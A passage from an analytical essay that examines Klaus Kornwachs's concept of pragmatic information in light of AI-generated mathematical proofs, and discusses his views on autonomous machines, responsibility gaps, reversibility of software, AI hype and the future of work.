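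0.96 · log₂(0.96/0.95) + 0.04 · log₂(0.04/0.05) ≈ 0.0016 bits

The earlier fall is about 0.0083 bits, roughly five times as much. Kornwachs thinks such comparisons remain at the level of statistics. They also apply to any receiver that assigns probabilities, including a spam filter.

So an algorithm-like process produced something that had pragmatic information for its readers, which looks like a counterexample to the 1988 premise. Kornwachs could reply that the effect occurred in human readers and that the file contained no pragmatic information until they opened it. But a human mathematician's proof also has no effect until someone reads it. If generating pragmatic information means causing an effect in a reader, both the mathematician and the machine do it. Kornwachs could mean something that happens in the sender instead, but then he has to say what that is. In 2022 he openly sidesteps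 this problem by assuming a sender that has knowledge and is capable of intentions.

### When machines read machines

The reply about human readers gets weaker when AI systems work on each other's results. In a comment under Aaronson's post, the mathematician Pace Nielsen mentions a project in which people contribute money and AI agents to a joint search for a proof of P ≠ NP. If one agent shows that an approach must fail, and another reads this and tries something else instead, the second agent's behaviour has changed in a way that is neither routine nor random. This meets Kornwachs's conditions for pragmatic information, even if no human has read the message.

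Kornwachs has a better answer based on "semantic closure", a term he takes from the biologist Howard Pattee. A program's output makes sense only if someone has decided, before the program runs, what its symbols refer to. According to Pattee, only the living cell creates and maintains by itself the connection between symbols and what they refer to. Kornwachs concludes that a computer merely extends the semantic closure of the people who use it. On this view, the agents exchange messages about P and NP in a language whose meaning comes from human mathematicians.

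This answer still holds in the case of the agents, but it now depends on where the symbols got their meaning rather than on pragmatic information. A cell has its own semantic closure but doesn't understand mathematics, so semantic closure isn't enough for understanding. It may still be necessary, but children also adopt meanings from other people, so Kornwachs would have to explain why a machine can't.

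### Solving and understanding

The AI proofs also show that a message can change what people believe before they understand it. Aaronson adjusted his confidence within a day or so, though he made clear that he understood little of the proofs so far. He could do this because both proofs came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step mechanically. Such checking lets mathematicians learn that a theorem is true without learning why. An extreme case is the proof that Levent Alpöge obtained from Anthropic's models of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) puts its Lean code at 17.4 million lines, which would take 201 days to read at one line per second without sleeping.

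This is a difficulty for a theory that measures information by its effect. A message can have a large effect on a receiver who understands little of it, even a human expert. Its effect therefore doesn't show that the receiver understood it, whether the receiver is a person or a machine.

Mathematicians have been debating a similar distinction. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Terence Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields Medalists, including himself. They accept that language models can solve major open problems in many fields, but regard solving problems as a means to conceptual understanding and insight. Sang-il Oum, a mathematician at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science, told the journalist 정 (2026) in *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다* that people without mathematical expertise now write papers about problems they have "solved" with a language model, often without understanding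 the content.

Kornwachs could use this distinction, since it separates performance from understanding as he does. But the medallists worry about whether *people* will still understand mathematics. A mathematician could share that worry and still believe that the models understand their proofs.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but thinks that what counts as understanding changes. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he cites the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages and is too long for any one mathematician to fully absorb. If we say that mathematicians as a group understand it, then understanding a proof doesn't require any one person to understand all of it.

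Kornwachs defines understanding as integrating information into existing knowledge, which suggests a test. Someone who understands the result about permanents should be able to use it, for example to work out that rewriting a permanent as the determinant of a larger table requires that table to be enormous. AI systems can draw such conclusions too, so if integration means using a result in this way, they pass at least part of the test. But Kornwachs also writes that information must relate to an understanding subject, ideally a human being. In that case, we have to know whether a machine is such a subject before we can say that it understands, and we can't find that out by measuring pragmatic information.

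## What does he say about AI hype and the myths of the intelligent machine?

Kornwachs takes up exaggerated ideas about machines in *Warum die digitale Transformation Revolution und Gestaltungauftrag* ("Why the digital transformation is a revolution and a design task"), an essay for the 2016/17 annual report of TRUMPF, a German manufacturer of machine tools and lasers. He doesn't speak of "myths" there, but he objects to the way people talk about autonomous machines and to the slogans they use for the digital revolution.

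### Is an autonomous machine autonomous?

We call robots, self-driving cars and some weapons "autonomous systems". Kornwachs writes that, strictly speaking, they are still regulators, devices that hold some quantity at a target value. His example of an early regulator is the centrifugal governor that James Watt built into his steam engine in 1788. When the engine speeds up, two balls swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine down. If it runs too slowly, the balls drop and the valve opens again. Nobody has to watch the speed any more, and Kornwachs sees this as the beginning of automation.

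Today's systems also work out their target values from past measurements. A thermostat (not his example) shows the difference. An ordinary one keeps a room at 20 degrees because somebody set it to 20. A learning one might move its target a fifth of the way towards whatever temperature the residents last chose:

new target = old target + 0.2 · (chosen temperature − old target)

If the residents turn the thermostat up to 22 degrees every evening, the target rises to 20.4, then 20.72, and gradually approaches 22. The thermostat calculates these targets itself, but a person chose the factor 0.2 and decided that it should follow the residents' habits rather than, say, their gas budget. Kornwachs calls this kind of learning the automation of automation and thinks it is more than a steady improvement on older technology. Still, he insists that people write the algorithms and deliberately give them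 the ability to learn.

This usefully corrects the idea that a machine's goals come from nowhere, but it tells us less about what the machine can do or whether it thinks. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow used feedback to explain purposeful behaviour in machines and in people, such as someone bringing a glass of water to their mouth. If being a regulator ruled out autonomy, we might not be autonomous either. Kornwachs would have to show that our targets are our own in a way that a machine's cannot be.

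### Who answers for a robot?

Kornwachs's 2019 article on smart robots describes responsibility gaps that go further than a dispute over who pays. As *Recht und Ethik im digitalen Zeitalter* reports, he thinks we may be unable to identify anyone as responsible for what the machines do, even though it seems natural to hold the people who write the algorithms responsible.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias had described a similar problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). We usually hold people responsible for what they can control, but the makers of a learning machine cannot fully control or predict its behaviour. Suppose nobody thought to set a limit that keeps a delivery robot out of playgrounds. The robot learns that a short cut through one saves time, and it knocks over a child. The manufacturer says the robot learned the route while working for the delivery company, and the company says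 it followed the manual. In the TRUMPF essay, Kornwachs had remarked that developers of learning algorithms *trust* the learning to stay within the limits they set.

But people are still responsible for the decision to start something, even if they can't control it afterward. We blame someone who lets a barrel roll down a hill, even though they can't steer it once they let go. The law can also assign liability without blame. In Germany, the keeper of a car generally has to pay for the harm it causes on the road even if they did nothing wrong, and legislators could extend this rule to robots. That would settle who pays for the child's treatment but not who is to blame, and perhaps nobody is if everyone took reasonable care.

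The best time to prevent a gap is therefore before the robot leaves the depot. Kornwachs's article discusses ethically defensible rules for this stage at length. In a related demand, the Hambach Declaration by Germany's data protection authorities calls for a clear assignment of responsibility when organisations use AI, according to the same editorial.

### Software that we can withdraw

Kornwachs also sees reason for caution even when a program does exactly what its programmers intended. A program that runs part of a business contains a theory of how that business works. Once the company relies on the program, that theory determines what happens there, but every theory holds only within limits. An insurer's program might, for example, send only large claims to a human investigator, on the theory that small frauds aren't worth a fraudster's trouble. Fraudsters could then submit hundreds of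 small claims, and the program would pass them all without malfunctioning.

Kornwachs writes that in science we only ever have "der Stand des neuesten Irrtums", the latest state of error, and that technology is likewise only ever the latest faulty design. He concludes that we can try out a great deal, as long as we design it to be reversible, at least in principle. In the English version, he is more reassuring and says that most processes *are* reversible.

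The German version is easier to defend, because reversibility takes deliberate effort. If the insurer replaces half its clerks and regrets it five years later, the clerks will have found other work and nobody will have trained new ones. To keep the decision reversible, the company would have to keep paying people to do by hand what the program does more cheaply. A manager who bought the program to save money will not want to do that, and the essay doesn't explain who should pay for it.

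Kornwachs also wants the people affected to take part in the design, within limits. He says business partners must have a say in what a technical system does, but customers who attend design workshops or test products in "living labs" are not really developing anything and can't, because they lack the expertise. He still values such events because they let users and manufacturers talk to each other and make people feel that they are participating.

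That feeling is a poor substitute if the system determines how someone works. An experienced clerk may not be able to program, but she knows which claims the program will get wrong. Kornwachs is right that participation requires competence, but that can be a reason to provide it. Since 2021, German law has let a works council, the body employees elect to represent them, call in an expert at the employer's expense when it has to assess AI.

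### An unstoppable force?

According to the publisher's description of Kornwachs's *KI und die Disruption der Arbeit*, we are not at the mercy of an unstoppable force, because we brought the development about ourselves. This argument is weak as it stands, because people can together cause something that none of them can stop alone, as drivers do in a traffic jam. For example, an insurer that distrusts the new programs may have to buy them anyway if its competitors use them to cut prices.

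Kornwachs gives a better reason in the TRUMPF essay. The steam engine alone did not industrialise England. The country also had capital, raw materials, poor small farmers who needed work, and colonial policies that opened up new markets. He says law and economic structures likewise partly determine how digital technology develops. A law that required every insurer to let a person review rejected claims would remove some of the pressure on the cautious one. Kornwachs writes that "we as a society" have enormous freedom to shape digitalisation, but a single company or worker has much less, and even a whole country has less if its firms compete with firms abroad.

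He thinks fear won't help anyone use this freedom, and neither will "Kampfbegriffe", battle cries that attach "4.0" to everything in a company. The number comes from "Industrie 4.0", a name for a fourth industrial revolution. Henning Kagermann helped launch it in 2011, when he was co-president of acatech, the German engineering academy to which Kornwachs belongs.

### What slogans are for

Slogans may be more useful than Kornwachs allows. The sociologists Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski (2023), in *Technologieversprechen Künstliche Intelligenz*, argue that promises have driven AI in Germany since the 1970s. Researchers, companies and ministries have to decide whether to invest in a technology before anyone knows how well it will work. A promise gives them a common direction. It has to be general enough to interest many of them, but close enough to current research that they don't dismiss it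 as fantasy. Their money then pays for work that makes the promise more concrete, which attracts others.

The German field began on a small scale in February 1975, when about thirty researchers met in Bonn and agreed to circulate a newsletter. Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski interpret its first issue, from May of that year, as a promise about the technology. Critics in the United States and Britain were attacking AI because researchers had not delivered what they promised in the 1950s, but the Germans carried on almost undisturbed. Commercial interest followed in the 1980s, then a slump around 1990 and consolidation. The promises have grown again since the 2010s, and the two sociologists consider the present hype unprecedented.

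If they are right, a slogan can help to bring about what it exaggerates. Kornwachs complains that an engineer can't tell from "Industrie 4.0" what to build, but the slogan can persuade a board to pay for the engineer. Publishers also know that exaggeration can persuade. The description of Kornwachs's *AI and the Reinvention of Work* says that what the technology can do now is "nothing compared to what we can expect in the future". A few lines later, it says that readers will find parts of the debate about AI and work exaggerated once they have read the book.

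In 2023, Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski expected no new AI slump soon. They also expected that not all the promises or fears about AI would come true, which was almost certain to be right.

### Work after the routine

Kornwachs's criticism of hype has held up better than that of sceptics who relied on the machines being weak. In the TRUMPF essay, he wrote that the question was now which autonomous systems we want and how autonomous they should be, and no longer whether they are feasible. That question becomes more urgent as machines improve.

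His picture of future work is harder to judge. As the publisher describes it, people will probably do more creative and less routine work, and employment will shift from fixed jobs towards tasks that people take on more freely. The German description of his book calls this a range of things we *could want*. We can't refute a wish with employment figures, but we can use them to check whether work is changing in that direction.

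In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen analysed American payroll records up to mid-2025. They found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent since late 2022, relative to less exposed jobs. Experienced workers in the same jobs saw no such decline, and overall employment kept growing. The losses were concentrated in jobs where AI tends to replace human work rather than assist it.

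As Kornwachs would expect, the figures up to that point showed no sign of mass unemployment, but they don't show that work is becoming more creative either. His essay assumes that algorithms relieve us of routine procedures, which was a reasonable description of what they did at the time. Machines can now do more than routine work, including proving famous conjectures, so it isn't obvious that the creative part of a job will be left to people.

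Routine work also trains people. A young clerk reads hundreds of reports about ordinary burst pipes, and after a few years she notices when one is odd. If a program handles all the ordinary reports, the insurer can offer its experienced staff more interesting work for a while, but it will need another way to train their replacements.
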